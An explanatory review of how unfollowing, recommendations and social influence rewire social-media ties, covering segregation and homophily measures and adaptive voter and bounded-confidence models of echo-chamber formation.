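# Recommendations, unfollowing and opinion homogeneity: how social media ties are rewired

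## Ties, homophily and the feedback loop: concepts and measures

On social media, a tie is a connection through which one user sees another's posts, such as a follow on X (formerly Twitter) or Instagram, or a friendship on Facebook. A follow runs one way, while a friendship requires both people to agree. Users can add and drop ties to change whose posts they see. Researchers who model these changes often treat them as rewiring, in which a new tie replaces an old one and the total number stays about the same.

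Rewiring could matter for public opinion because it may reinforce itself. If people drop accounts they disagree with and follow accounts closer to their own views, the posts they read grow more alike. Those posts may shift their opinions, which then changes which accounts they drop next. Even before social media, ties between dissimilar people dissolved at a higher rate than ties between similar ones, according to *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of decades of research on personal networks. On social media, users can end a tie with a tap or two, and software suggests replacements.

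### One turn of the loop

Ines is an invented user with an opinion on one issue, say a charge on driving into the city centre. Opinions range from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). Hers is 0.1, and she follows four accounts, whose posts are at −0.5, −0.25, 0.2 and 0.35. She behaves according to the simulation model in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The model assumes bounded confidence, meaning that only opinions within a set distance of a person's own can influence that person. Ines accepts opinions less than 0.4 away from hers, so her range is −0.3 to 0.5. Sasahara, Chen and colleagues call a post inside such a range concordant and a post outside it discordant.

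Ines sees the discordant post at −0.5 in her feed and unfollows its author. The platform suggests another account, which happens to stand at 0.4, and she follows it. Before the swap, the three posts she took seriously averaged 0.1, her own position, so they didn't change her opinion. Now she has four such posts, and they average 0.175. If she moves halfway towards that average each time she reads her feed, she stands at 0.1375 after one reading and about 0.156 after two.

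Ines's range of acceptable opinions has moved with her, and its lower edge is now about −0.244. The account at −0.25 was within that range two sessions ago but is now discordant, although its owner's opinion has not changed. If she drops that account too, the remaining three average about 0.32 and the pull on her gets stronger.

Each step in this loop is an assumption that could fail. She might scroll past the first post, or the suggested account might post only about football. She might also read everything without changing her opinion. Her feed would then become more agreeable, but the loop would stop once she had unfollowed every account she disagreed with. It continues only if opinions change, either hers or those of the people she follows.

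### Cutting a tie, and seeing posts without one

Ines could have chosen a milder or harsher option than unfollowing. On X, muting an account removes its posts from the user's timeline without unfollowing it or notifying its owner. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Well-being tools*, snoozing hides a person's posts for 30 days, and unfollowing hides them indefinitely while the two remain friends. Unfriending removes the person from the friends list without notifying them.

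Blocking also changes the blocked person's feed. When one X account blocks another, any follows between them end, and neither can follow the other while the block lasts. The blocked person can still read the blocker's public posts but cannot like, reply to or repost them. On Facebook, a block ends the friendship and hides each person's posts from the other.

Muting on X and unfollowing on Facebook both stop the flow of posts, so they cut or suspend the tie in the sense used here, but the connection stays on the list of follows or friends. Researchers who compare two snapshots of such a list will therefore detect unfriending but miss muting and Facebook unfollowing.

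Following an account is also different from being shown its posts. X gives users a Following timeline, with posts only from accounts they follow, and a For you timeline that mixes in recommended posts. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) covers what people in the United States saw in their main Facebook feed, excluding advertisements. From April to June 2026, 20.2% of views were of posts from friends and 36.6% were of recommended posts from sources the viewer had no connection with. Groups, followed pages and a residual category made up the rest. A Facebook user who replaced every friend would thus directly change about a fifth of the feed.

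A feed algorithm selects and orders posts, including posts from accounts the user does not follow, while a people recommender suggests accounts to follow or befriend. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* draws its candidates from sources such as friends of friends and members of shared groups, then ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with them. When a user accepts a friend of a friend, the new tie completes a triangle, which network researchers call triadic closure. They call two users structurally similar when the two share many contacts, regardless of their opinions. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, unfollowing an account helps the system avoid recommending similar ones. If Ines unfollows one account, she may therefore miss suggestions for others she has never seen.

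### Selection, influence and homophily

Two processes drive the loop, and each makes connected people more alike. In social selection, people form ties with those who are similar to them and drop ties with those who differ, as Ines did when she unfollowed. In social influence, people change their opinions because of what the people they are connected to say, as Ines did when she read the new feed.

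Homophily is the degree to which connected users are more alike than chance would produce. If 90% of a platform's users support one party, a supporter of that party who follows people at random will end up with about 90% co-partisans (supporters of the same party) and 10% counter-partisans (supporters of the opposing one), even with no preference for agreement. McPherson and colleagues call this chance similarity "baseline homophily" and any similarity beyond it "inbreeding homophily", which is the sense used here.

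Even when ties between similar people are more common than chance would predict, this does not show that people prefer them. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) separates outcome homophily, the pattern observed in the network, from choice homophily, the personal preference that may or may not help produce it. Adults do associate with people who share their politics, but McPherson and colleagues found it unclear whether the reason was politics itself or other traits that go with it. People meet at work, at church and in the neighbourhood, and those they meet there may share their politics along with other traits. A recommender that matches users by shared contacts could also produce politically similar ties online.

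Connected people may also have become similar after they formed a tie, through influence rather than selection. *A Nontrivial Interplay between Triadic Closure, Preferential, and Anti-Preferential Attachment* (2022) lists studies in which influence was stronger, others in which selection was stronger, and one that detected neither. The two are hard to tell apart, and *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024) explains that this is even harder with data from a single point in time.

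### Agreement among connected users, division among all

Comparing opinions only between connected users cannot distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. Suppose that 50 of 100 users hold an opinion of −0.5, the other 50 hold +0.5, and everybody follows only people in their own camp. Each user agrees perfectly with every account in their feed, but two users picked at random are a full point apart about half the time. If all 100 users held an opinion of 0.1 instead, each would still agree perfectly with every account in their feed, but there would be no division in the population.

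Opinion homogeneity is similarity of opinion among connected users. Segregation is a scarcity of ties between opinion groups. Polarization is the division of a population's opinions into distinct groups. These groups need not be extreme, so camps at −0.3 and +0.3 would qualify. Selection alone can produce homogeneity and segregation without changing polarization, because moving ties doesn't change anyone's opinion. Below, "echo chamber" means a group that is both segregated and alike in opinion. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters, and it can rise while disagreement on issues stays the same.

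The literature uses "polarization" and "homogeneity" loosely. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, compute a "subjective polarization index" from the opinion distances between followers and the accounts they follow. They note that it captures homogeneity in a user's surroundings rather than polarization of the population, which they measure using the distances between all pairs of users, connected or not. Because a result's label is a poor guide to what was measured, it helps to check which pairs the researchers compared.

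### The segregation index

To measure segregation, Sasahara and colleagues sort users into two groups, C₊ and C₋, and compare the number of ties between the groups with the number that chance would give:

s = 1 − E_b / (2d · |C₊| · |C₋|)

E_b is the observed number of cross-group ties, |C₊| and |C₋| are the group sizes, and d is the density of the network, the share of possible ties that exist. In a network of 100 users and 400 follows, the size of the small simulations, each user could follow 99 others, so there are 9,900 possible ties and the density is 400/9,900, or about 0.0404. With 50 users in each group, there are 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 possible ties between the groups, since a follow can run in either direction. If ties formed at random, about 5,000 × 0.0404 = 202 of these would be expected to exist. If only 40 exist, s = 1 − 40/202, or about 0.80.

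A value of 1 means there are no cross-group ties, and 0 means there are as many as expected by chance. The idea comes from *Segregation in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978), which constructed a measure for two-way relations. Freeman's measure was 0 whenever cross-group ties were more common than expected by chance. In that case, the formula above gives a negative value, as does *netseg* (Bojanowski, 2025), a software package for such measures.

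McPherson and colleagues cite research on American pupils in which third-graders had two thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would produce, and middle-school pupils had only 10% as many. On this index, those results would be roughly 0.33 and 0.90.

Why not just report the share of ties that stay within a group? Because that share depends on how large the groups are. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, go through sixteen measures for ordinary networks and call the raw share unreliable for comparing networks whose groups differ in size. Keeping the 400 ties and the 40 that cross, and changing only the split between the groups, shows how much this matters:

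| Group sizes | Ties within a group | Cross-group ties expected by chance | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 90% | 202 | 0.80 |
| 80 and 20 | 90% | 129 | 0.69 |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 73 | 0.45 |

The index combines follows in both directions between groups, so 20 follows each way score the same as 38 one way and 2 the other. Coleman's index, an older measure on Saxena and colleagues' list, gives each group its own value and would show the difference. Scores also depend on how the researcher defines the groups. In their simulations, Sasahara and colleagues split users at an opinion of zero, which puts users at −0.05 and +0.05 in different groups. For real Twitter data, they used political labels that earlier researchers had spread through the network from user to user. Labels made that way already follow the network's structure, so some of the segregation in such data comes from the method.

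The value of s can also be high in a population that is not polarized. For example, 100 users might be spread evenly from −1 to +1, with each following four people chosen at random from those less than 0.4 away. Only the 40 or so users within 0.4 of zero can have ties that cross it, and on average a quarter of their ties do. About 40 of the 400 ties therefore cross zero, and s is again about 0.80.

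### The homophily index

Zhao and colleagues avoid drawing groups. They ask what share of the accounts each user follows is concordant and average that share over all users, so that a person with five ties counts as much as a person with five hundred. Ines began with three concordant accounts out of four, a share of 0.75, and had 1.00 right after the swap. The index rescales the average:

homophily index = (observed concordant share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

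It is 1 when every tie is concordant and 0 when ties are only as concordant as expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues also set it to 0 when ties are less concordant than that.

The chance share is the probability that two random users are within the tolerance ε of each other. For opinions spread uniformly from −1 to +1, one can draw every possible pair as a point in a square with sides of length 2 and area 4. The discordant pairs fill two triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length 2 − ε. Together the triangles have the area (2 − ε)², so the discordant share is (2 − ε)²/4, and what remains is

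chance share = 1 − (1 − ε/2)² = ε − ε²/4

The small subtraction accounts for users near the ends of the line. With ε = 0.4, a user in the middle accepts a stretch of 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of the population, while a user at the very end has neighbours on only one side and accepts 20%. The average over all users is 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36. If the observed concordant share is 0.70, the index is (0.70 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.53.

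The preprint by Zhao and colleagues has ε²/8 in place of ε²/4. This must be a typo, because the printed formula gives a probability of 1.5 at ε = 2, where everybody accepts everybody. The error has little effect at ordinary tolerances. In the example, the printed formula would give a chance share of 0.38 and an index of 0.52.

A more serious problem with their use of the index is that they keep the chance share fixed at its starting value, for uniform opinions, while opinions in the simulations change. If the 100 users drift into two tight camps of 50 and their ties stay random, about half of all ties are concordant, because each user shares a camp with about half the population. The index then rises to about 0.2 without any rewiring. If everyone agreed, it would reach 1. Recomputing the chance share from current opinions removes the problem in the two-camp case, because the chance share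 also becomes about half and the index returns to zero.

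## Models in which people change either their opinion or their contacts

In one turn of the loop, Ines swapped an account and then shifted her opinion towards the posts that remained. The simplest models of the feedback separate these two changes. At each step, one person either moves a tie or changes their opinion, and a single number sets how often each happens. Most of the models come from physicists, who call such systems adaptive or coevolving networks. Sayama, Pestov and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Complex Systems with Adaptive Networks*, trace the work on opinions to two similar models from 2006, one by Zanette and Gil and one by Holme and Newman.

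### Hundreds of opinions

Holme and Newman, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (2006), place ties at random among a fixed number of people and give each person one of many possible opinions. Their main simulations have 3,200 people, 6,400 ties and 320 opinions. Each person has four ties on average (the network's mean degree), and each opinion starts with about ten holders. Ties run both ways, like Facebook friendships. Opinions are only labels, so two people either share one or they don't.

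At each step the computer picks a person at random. With probability φ, that person picks one of their ties at random and moves its other end to a random person who shares their opinion. Otherwise, they copy the opinion of a random contact.

If φ is 1, nobody changes their mind. Ties move one by one until each joins two people who agree, and the network splits into about 320 groups with ten members on average. If φ is 0, ties don't move, and opinions spread by copying until everyone in each connected part of the network has the same opinion. In a random network with a mean degree of 4, a single connected part contains about 98% of the people, so nearly everyone ends up agreeing.

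There is a threshold between these extremes. Holme and Newman ran the model 10,000 times for each setting and put the threshold at φ = 0.458 ± 0.008 for a mean degree of 4 and ten people per opinion. Above it, many small groups remain, and even the largest contains a negligible share of a big population. Below it, one group contains a substantial share of the population, and the other groups are small. The threshold changes with the mean degree and the number of people per opinion.

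On both sides of the threshold, every run ends with no ties between people who disagree. Holme and Newman call this the "consensus state", which is a confusing name because 320 separate groups with 320 different opinions would also count. As long as a tie joins two people who disagree, one of them can still adopt the other's opinion or move the tie, so a run cannot settle until no such ties are left. Complete opinion homogeneity among contacts therefore cannot be used to infer how much people rewire. φ determines whether one large group or many small ones remain.

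Real groups could be near such a threshold. At the threshold, the sizes of the simulated groups roughly follow a power law, with many small groups and a few very large ones. The sizes of religious groups do too, and Holme and Newman suggest a possible link. But they acknowledge that other processes produce the same pattern, so the similarity is weak evidence for the model.

### Two opinions and the fragmentation transition

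Most later work uses a version with two opinions, the adaptive voter model. *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics* (Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2007) starts with an even split of opinions and gives everyone the same number of random ties. At each step, a random person looks at one random contact. If the two agree, nothing happens. If they disagree, the person either replaces the contact with a random person who shares their opinion, with probability p, or adopts the contact's opinion, with probability 1 − p. Unlike in the Holme–Newman model, people never drop a contact they agree with.

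With four ties per person, the fragmentation transition occurs at p ≈ 0.38. Below that value, nearly everyone ends up in one connected network with one opinion. Above it, the network breaks into two large parts of about equal size, each unanimous and opposed to the other. This threshold isn't directly comparable with Holme and Newman's 0.458 because the rules and the number of opinions differ.

The population in this model is evenly split from the start, so rewiring does not create the division of opinion. Fast rewiring locks in the split before copying can erase it, while slow rewiring leaves time for one opinion to die out. A platform whose users dropped contacts more readily, rather than staying connected and copying each other, would thus have a more segregated network but keep more variety of opinion.

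Below the threshold, unanimity takes a very long time to arrive. The share of ties that join people who disagree drops quickly to a plateau, which is about a third of all ties on a fixed network where each person has four. The sizes of the two camps then drift at random until one happens to disappear. Vazquez and colleagues show that the number of turns per person this takes is proportional to the size of the population, so a million people would need something like a million turns each. The time to fragmentation grows only with the logarithm of the population. For a network as large as a social media platform, the plateau describes slow rewiring more realistically than the unanimous end state does.

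### Why simple estimates of the threshold are too high

Suppose the two camps have almost separated, and the last tie between people who disagree joins Amir and Bea, who each have four contacts. If Amir drops Bea, the number of disagreeing ties falls by one. If he adopts her opinion, he agrees with her but disagrees with his three other contacts, so the number rises by two. Disagreement dies out if the losses outweigh the gains. If p is the probability that he drops her, the two balance when p = 2(1 − p), or p = 2/3. The general formula that Vazquez and colleagues derive, (μ − 2)/(μ − 1) for μ ties per person, gives the same value, but the threshold in their simulations is 0.38.

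The calculation goes wrong because it treats Amir's three new disagreements as separate, although all of them involve Amir. If one of his old contacts persuades him to return to his old opinion, all three disappear at once. Böhme and Gross (2010), in *Analytical calculation of fragmentation transitions in adaptive networks*, keep track of groups of ties that share a person in this way. For people with three contacts each, this gives a threshold of 1/3, compared with 1/2 when the ties are treated as independent. A refined version, which allows for people with different numbers of contacts, agrees very well with simulations of a million people. *Moment-Closure Approximations for Discrete Adaptive Networks* (2012) tested several standard approximations on this model, though, and found that more sophisticated ones could do worse.

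### Follows that run one way

Users of X or Instagram choose whom they follow but have little say in who follows them. *Early fragmentation in the adaptive voter model on directed networks* (Zschaler, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) builds this asymmetry into the two-opinion model. At each step, the simulation picks a follow at random. If the two users disagree, the follower either switches to a random account that shares the follower's opinion (probability p) or copies the opinion of the account they follow (probability 1 − p). Each user always follows the same number of accounts, but their number of followers can change.

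Their simple estimate of the threshold is

p_c = 1 − 1/[⟨k⟩(κ + 1)]

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of accounts a user follows. The follower in each follow also follows some number of other accounts, and κ is that number averaged over all follows and divided by ⟨k⟩. Users who follow many accounts count more often in this average, so κ is larger when users differ a lot in how many accounts they follow. If the numbers vary only as much as chance would produce (a Poisson distribution), κ is 1.

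The formula comes from counting disagreements, as in the example of Amir and Bea. With ⟨k⟩ = 8 and κ = 1, a user who changes opinion in an almost separated network resolves one disagreement but creates, on average, eight new ones with other followed accounts and eight more with followers. Dropping the account instead would remove one disagreement and create none. The two effects balance at p = 15/16, or about 0.94. With ⟨k⟩ = 4, they balance at p = 7/8, or about 0.88.

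In simulations with ⟨k⟩ = 8, the threshold was about 0.79. The estimate is too high because the new disagreements all involve one user and can vanish together. With ⟨k⟩ = 4, the estimate was much less accurate. In a typical run shown by Zschaler and colleagues, a network of 10,000 users broke up at p = 0.1, far below the predicted threshold of 0.88. Networks in which most users follow few accounts and a handful follow very many also fragmented early.

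Users who follow few accounts cause this early fragmentation. Those who follow only one or two rarely encounter disagreement, so they rarely change their opinion. Users who follow many accounts change theirs more often, and each change leaves them disagreeing with most of their followers, some of whom unfollow them. Over time, followers gather around the users who follow few accounts.

Eventually, a few of these users may share an opinion and follow only each other. They then never see a disagreeing post, so they never change their opinion or unfollow anyone. Outsiders can join such a circle, and once everyone they follow is in it, they cannot leave either. In one simulated network of 100 users, five users who each followed one account formed a ring, and two others with the opposite opinion followed each other. These two circles grew until every user belonged to one of them. The last users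 to join were those who followed many accounts, and they switched sides repeatedly before they settled.

If the number of accounts each user follows varies by chance around an average of eight, only about 0.3% of users follow exactly one. With an average of four, about 7% do, so closed circles form far more easily.

To test whether the concentration of followers causes the early break-up, Zschaler and colleagues ran a variant with ⟨k⟩ = 4 in which users also swapped accounts they agreed with for other accounts they agreed with. These swaps neither create nor remove disagreement, but they stop followers from piling up around the users who rarely change. The network no longer broke up early, but at a sharp threshold close to the one the bundle-counting method predicts. This is good evidence that the concentration of followers causes the early break-up in the model.

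It is less clear how far the mechanism applies to real platforms. By the simple formula, if users followed 200 accounts on average, the network would hold together unless they rewired in at least 399 of every 400 disagreements. But an online disagreement may well change a mind less than once in 400 times, so the network could still split. Even in a closed circle, users could still see outside opinions in recommended posts from accounts they don't follow.

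### Permanent ties and limited choices

Sayama and colleagues report that these models are often criticized as too far from real opinion formation to connect with observations. They answer that a more realistic model of how culture spreads shows the same transition, and that voter-like models predicted the results of laboratory experiments on the movement of locusts and fish. But experiments on how animals choose a direction are a poor test of whether people unfollow those they disagree with. It would be more useful to relax the models' assumptions one at a time and see which results still hold.

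All the models so far keep the number of ties constant and let people drop any of them, but few people would cut off a close relative over a political disagreement. Jang, San Miguel and Min (2026), in *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links*, make a random share of the ties permanent. A person who disagrees with a permanent contact always adopts that contact's opinion. If a fifth of ties are permanent, people must choose rewiring a quarter more often to drop the same number of contacts, so the network fragments only at a higher rewiring probability.

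Permanent ties have a second effect once there are enough of them to form one large connected network of their own. With four ties per person, this happens when a third of all ties are permanent. Rewiring can then no longer split the population into two equal halves, however often people do it. Disagreement persists for a long time along the permanent ties, even when it has almost vanished elsewhere. In a finite population it eventually ends, typically with one group much larger than the other. A modest number of relatives and old friends could therefore keep opposing camps in contact, provided these ties are spread across the network at random. Jang and colleagues did not test permanent ties that cluster within camps, as family ties might.

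In *The Offended Voter Model* (2025), a tie disappears without replacement the first time it fails to change an opinion, whereas a rewired tie can be reused repeatedly. The paper finds no phase transition comparable to the one in rewiring models. The sharp threshold in those models therefore depends partly on the assumption that people who drop a contact always find another.

In the basic models, people who drop a contact can easily find another because they can choose from the whole population. *Opinion Formation in a Spatially Constrained Coevolving Nonlinear Voter Model* (2026) restricts people to others who live nearby, and those who find no suitable replacement can end up isolated. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), Veider, Jäger and Tang found that when people choose among the contacts of their contacts, the network breaks into many small pieces instead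 of two large ones.

### Choosing a new contact without knowing their opinion

People in the models above know the opinion of everyone they might connect to, but Ines knew nothing about the account the platform suggested. *Graph fission in an evolving voter model* (Durrett, Gleeson and colleagues, 2012) compares two rules for replacing a contact who disagrees. Under the first, people choose someone who shares their opinion, and under the second, they choose anyone at all.

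Basu and Sly (2015) proved in *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs* that both rules produce a transition in networks where each person has ties to a large share of the population. If copying is rare enough, the network quickly splits into two opposed communities, even when people choose new contacts at random. If a new contact disagrees, someone later drops that tie too. The network can therefore split even if people can't tell who agrees with them until they are connected.

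Simulations suggest that when copying is more common, one opinion takes over almost the whole network if people choose like-minded replacements, while both survive if people choose at random. Basu and Sly proved that both opinions survive under random choice but could not prove the takeover under the other rule. Random choice also makes the threshold depend on how evenly opinions are split at the start, according to *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015).

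### Random changes of opinion

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their contacts, such as a news story or a personal experience. In *Noise in Coevolving Networks*, Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2014) represent this as noise by having the person pick an opinion at random, with a small probability ε, after each step of the two-opinion model. However small ε is, the network never freezes, because somebody in a unanimous group eventually changes opinion and disagreement returns.

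In networks of 250 people with four ties each, the results depended on the combination of noise and rewiring. With very little noise (ε = 0.0001) and slow rewiring, the population spent long periods close to unanimity and then flipped to the other opinion. With the same noise and fast rewiring, the network kept splitting into two halves with opposite opinions and then rejoining. With much more noise (ε = 0.1), the network stayed connected, and about half the population held each opinion.

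In a large population, very little noise is enough to keep opinions mixed. For slow rewiring, Diakonova and colleagues derive an approximate noise limit, ε = 1/[1 + N/(2(1 − p))], above which a population of N people no longer spends most of its time near unanimity. With p = 0.2, the limit is about 0.006 for 250 people and about one random choice in 625,000 turns for a million people. Unanimity, which the noise-free model already reached very slowly, is therefore practically irrelevant to a large platform.

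Noise affects the network differently if only some people are subject to it. When a fifth of the people kept choosing opinions at random and rewiring was fast, those people lost all their ties, because they or their contacts broke a tie each time a random change produced a disagreement. Everyone else split into two camps, as before.

A network in one piece can still contain echo chambers. Diakonova and colleagues checked only whether some path of ties connected people. Timpanaro (2024), in *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model*, used an algorithm to find clusters from the ties alone in networks of about 1,000 people, then checked which opinions each cluster contained. With little noise and frequent rewiring, the network consisted of clusters that each had a clear majority opinion but remained connected to the others. Such clusters are closer to what people usually mean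 by echo chambers than the complete separation in the noise-free models. With more noise or less rewiring, the clusters merged into one community.

Timpanaro also tried a version in which people drop a contact who changes opinion. Clusters formed at lower rewiring rates in this version than when people rewired only after encountering someone who disagreed with them.

### Responding to several contacts at once

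In the basic model, a person looks at one contact at a time, so the chance of reacting rises in proportion to the share of contacts who disagree. Real people might ignore a lone dissenter but react when several contacts say the same thing. In *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*, Min and San Miguel (2017) set the probability that a person reacts, either by rewiring or by copying, to the disagreeing share raised to a power q. Setting q to 1 gives the basic model, while setting it to 2 makes the person react as if they looked at two contacts and both had to disagree.

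With eight ties per person, the simulations gave these results:

| q | Chance of reacting when 2 of 8 contacts disagree | Fragmentation threshold | Outcome below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | p ≈ 0.83 | Both opinions persist in one connected network |
| 1 | 25% | p ≈ 0.68 | Slow random drift to unanimity |
| 2 | 6% | p ≈ 0.47 | Everyone adopts one opinion without the long drift |

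The network breaks apart more easily when people ignore isolated disagreement (q = 2), and the change at the threshold is abrupt. When people react to the slightest disagreement (q = 0.5), the minority has a disproportionately large influence, and both opinions can coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size. With noise, the same three outcomes still occur, but the system no longer freezes in any of them, according to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Group Interactions* (2023).

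The value of q therefore matters a great deal, but the right value isn't obvious. Min and San Miguel cite a theory of social pressure that puts it below 1 and a fit to data on dying languages that gave 1.3, but neither figure comes from social media.

### More opinions, but no middle ground

Going from two opinions to three adds an intermediate outcome. In *Fragmentation transitions in multi-state voter models* (2012), the population may agree on one opinion, split into three camps, or break up partly, leaving two opinions. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) finds a series of thresholds, which depend on the initial number of opinions.

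However many opinions these models include, people can only switch from one to another in a single step. Ines could adopt a contact's position outright, but she could not move gradually towards the average of her feed. She would also be as ready to unfollow someone who supported the road charge slightly less than she did as someone who wanted to abolish it. With opinions on a continuous scale, people can move a little, tolerate small differences and unfollow only when a post is too far from their own opinion.

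## Models in which users unfollow accounts they disagree with

The rules for Ines in the opening example come from the model of Sasahara and colleagues. Its users react to posts, whereas people in the voter models react directly to a contact's opinion. Each user's screen shows a fixed number of the most recent posts from the accounts they follow.

At each step, the simulation picks a random user, who reads the screen. The user then moves towards the average of the concordant posts, those within the tolerance ε:

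new opinion = old opinion + μ × (average of concordant posts − old opinion)

The influence parameter μ sets how far the user's opinion moves toward the average. At 0, the opinion doesn't change, and at 1, the user adopts the average. If every post on the screen is discordant, the opinion stays the same whatever the value of μ.

The user also reposts a concordant post from the screen with probability p, or otherwise writes a new post stating their own opinion. With probability q, the user unfollows an account that put a discordant post on the screen and follows another one instead.

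Karim, another invented user, has an opinion of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.4 and μ = 0.5. His screen shows posts at 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6, which are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 away from his opinion. The first two are concordant and average 0.3, so he moves halfway there, to 0.25. The post at −0.6 doesn't change his opinion, but he unfollows its author with probability q. If he reposts the post at 0.5, his followers see an opinion of 0.5, although his own is 0.25. A follower at 0 would accept Karim's own opinion but not the repost.

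### Influence alone, rewiring alone, and both together

Sasahara and colleagues ran the model with 100 users and 400 follows, starting from random ties and evenly spread opinions. They compared runs in which users only changed their opinions (q = 0), only changed their ties (μ = 0) or did both.

When users influence one another's opinions but don't change whom they follow, opinions form clusters while the network stays roughly as mixed as it was at the start. Users in a tight cluster can therefore keep seeing posts from outside it that they disagree with.

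With rewiring alone, users replace the discordant accounts they follow until none are left. If nobody reposts, this produces the evenly spread population described earlier, which has a segregation index of about 0.80 and a homophily index of 1 but does not split into camps.

Only influence and unfollowing together produce separate groups that each share one opinion, and they do so quickly even when both are weak. The two processes speed each other up. In a random network, a user who follows four accounts and has a tolerance of 0.4 typically listens to only one or two of them. After some rewiring, the same user may listen to all four and settle on their average sooner. As opinions bunch together, users clearly disagree with any account they follow from another cluster and soon unfollow it.

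### How unfollowing changes the tolerance needed for agreement

Physicists had combined bounded confidence with the cutting of ties more than a decade earlier. In the model from *Consensus formation on adaptive networks* (Kozma and Barrat, 2007), the computer picks two connected people at a time. If their opinions differ by less than the tolerance, both may adopt the midpoint. If not, one of them may replace the other with a random person, without knowing that person's opinion in advance. A rewiring rate sets how often the computer tries to change a tie rather than the opinions. Opinions in this model run from 0 to 1, so the distances given here are doubled to match the scale from −1 to +1.

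On a fixed network, nearly everyone eventually agrees if the tolerance is above about 0.51. Rewiring raises this threshold, and faster rewiring raises it further, because people who can look for like-minded others cut ties with those they disagree with before they have had time to compromise.

At low tolerance, rewiring has the opposite effect and reduces the number of groups. Someone with five contacts and a tolerance of 0.2 has, on average, only one contact they can talk to, and many people have none. On a fixed network, these people remain alone or in tiny groups. If they can rewire, they keep searching until they find others whose opinions are within their tolerance, and the tiny groups merge into large ones. Unfollowing in this model makes complete agreement harder, but it leaves fewer distinct opinions when tolerance is low.

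The sharp cut-off in these models is implausible, since few people take a post seriously at a distance of 0.39 and ignore it completely at 0.41. Kozma and Barrat therefore tested a softer rule, under which people sometimes compromise across larger distances. People whose opinions differ by twice the tolerance compromise 37% of the time, and those who differ by three times the tolerance do so 14% of the time. Under this rule, everyone on a fixed network eventually agrees, however low the tolerance, so lasting division there depends on the sharp cut-off. When people can rewire, the population still divides if the tolerance is low enough.

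People may also tolerate contacts who no longer influence them. *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks* (Kan, Feng and Porter, 2021) gives each person two limits on differences of opinion, one for being influenced and one for cutting a tie. People who cut a tie are more likely to choose a replacement with a similar opinion. In networks of 1,000 people with about ten contacts each, agreement on a fixed network required an influence limit of about 0.52 on the scale used here. When people cut ties over small differences, the required limit rose to as much as 0.68.

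The outcome depended on whether communities formed before opinions converged. If communities formed first, people compromised only within them, and the division lasted. If opinions converged first, few ties between people who disagreed were left to cut. When the two processes took about equally long, the population sometimes reached a near-consensus, with two communities holding almost identical opinions. This happened in one run with an influence limit of 0.48, at which the population would have divided on a fixed network, so moderate rewiring can occasionally promote agreement.

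In these simulations, when people cut ties very readily, making them more open-minded by raising the influence limit unexpectedly left more small groups at the extremes. The moderates agreed with each other so quickly that they soon found people at either extreme too distant in opinion to keep as contacts.

### Three ways to find a replacement

In Sasahara's model, users can find a new account to follow in three ways. Under the random rule, they follow a randomly chosen user they don't already follow. Under the repost rule, they follow the original author of a post that an account they follow has reposted. Under the recommendation rule, the platform suggests a user who has recently posted something close to their own opinion.

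All three rules produce similar echo chambers, but recommendation produces them more than twice as fast, according to Sasahara and colleagues. This may be because a recommended account is concordant at the first attempt, whereas users choosing at random often need several attempts to find a concordant replacement. If opinions are evenly spread and the tolerance is 0.4, users in the middle accept 40% of accounts and need two and a half random attempts on average, while users at either end need five. Once two equal camps have formed, a random choice succeeds half the time, so users need two attempts on average.

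The random rule leads to the same outcome because users who disagree with a replacement account unfollow it too, as in the voter model that Basu and Sly studied.

Speed makes no difference to the end state of a simulation that reaches the same result either way, but it could matter in a public argument about a road charge, which may last only a few months. If camps took a year to form under random replacement and five months with recommendations, the recommender could determine whether they formed before people lost interest. Simulation steps don't translate into days, so the model can't be used to tell whether this happens on real platforms.

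The rules affect the finer structure of the network differently. Sasahara and colleagues examined closed triads, in which user A follows B and C, and B also follows C. The repost rule creates these directly. If Karim discovers someone through an account he follows, and that account also follows that person, his new follow closes the triad. All three then see much of the same material.

Reposts also favour hubs, which are accounts with very many followers. When an author's posts circulate widely, people who don't yet follow the author see them. Some of these people follow the author and repost in turn, so popular authors become more popular. Echo chambers can form without hubs, however. Zhao and colleagues got segregated camps in simulations without the heavily unequal follower counts of real platforms.

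### A stricter count of echo chambers

Sasahara and colleagues illustrated the emergence of echo chambers with plots from a single run, although they averaged 20 runs to show how the final opinions depend on tolerance. In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026) object to the use of a single run to illustrate emergence. They also object that the study did not measure reinforcement, meaning that members of a group do not drift apart over time. They rebuilt the model with random replacement and ran it 200 times, keeping the original 100 users and 400 follows.

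To count as an echo chamber in this study, a group must meet four conditions. Every member must be able to reach every other member along a chain of follows, and at most half of the members' follows may lead out of the group. The members' opinions must be practically identical, and the largest difference between them must never have grown during the group's existence. Every run ended with at least one such group. The average was 1.71 groups, which together held 97% of the users, and the number of groups fell as tolerance rose. The original result therefore held across repeated runs and under a strict definition.

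But the definition would also fit a population in complete agreement. In one example, Kataoka and colleagues count a single large group containing nearly everybody, all with the same opinion, as an echo chamber. The average number of echo chambers is below two, so many runs must have ended with a single group. The count is therefore good evidence that connected users agree, but weak evidence of how often the population divides.

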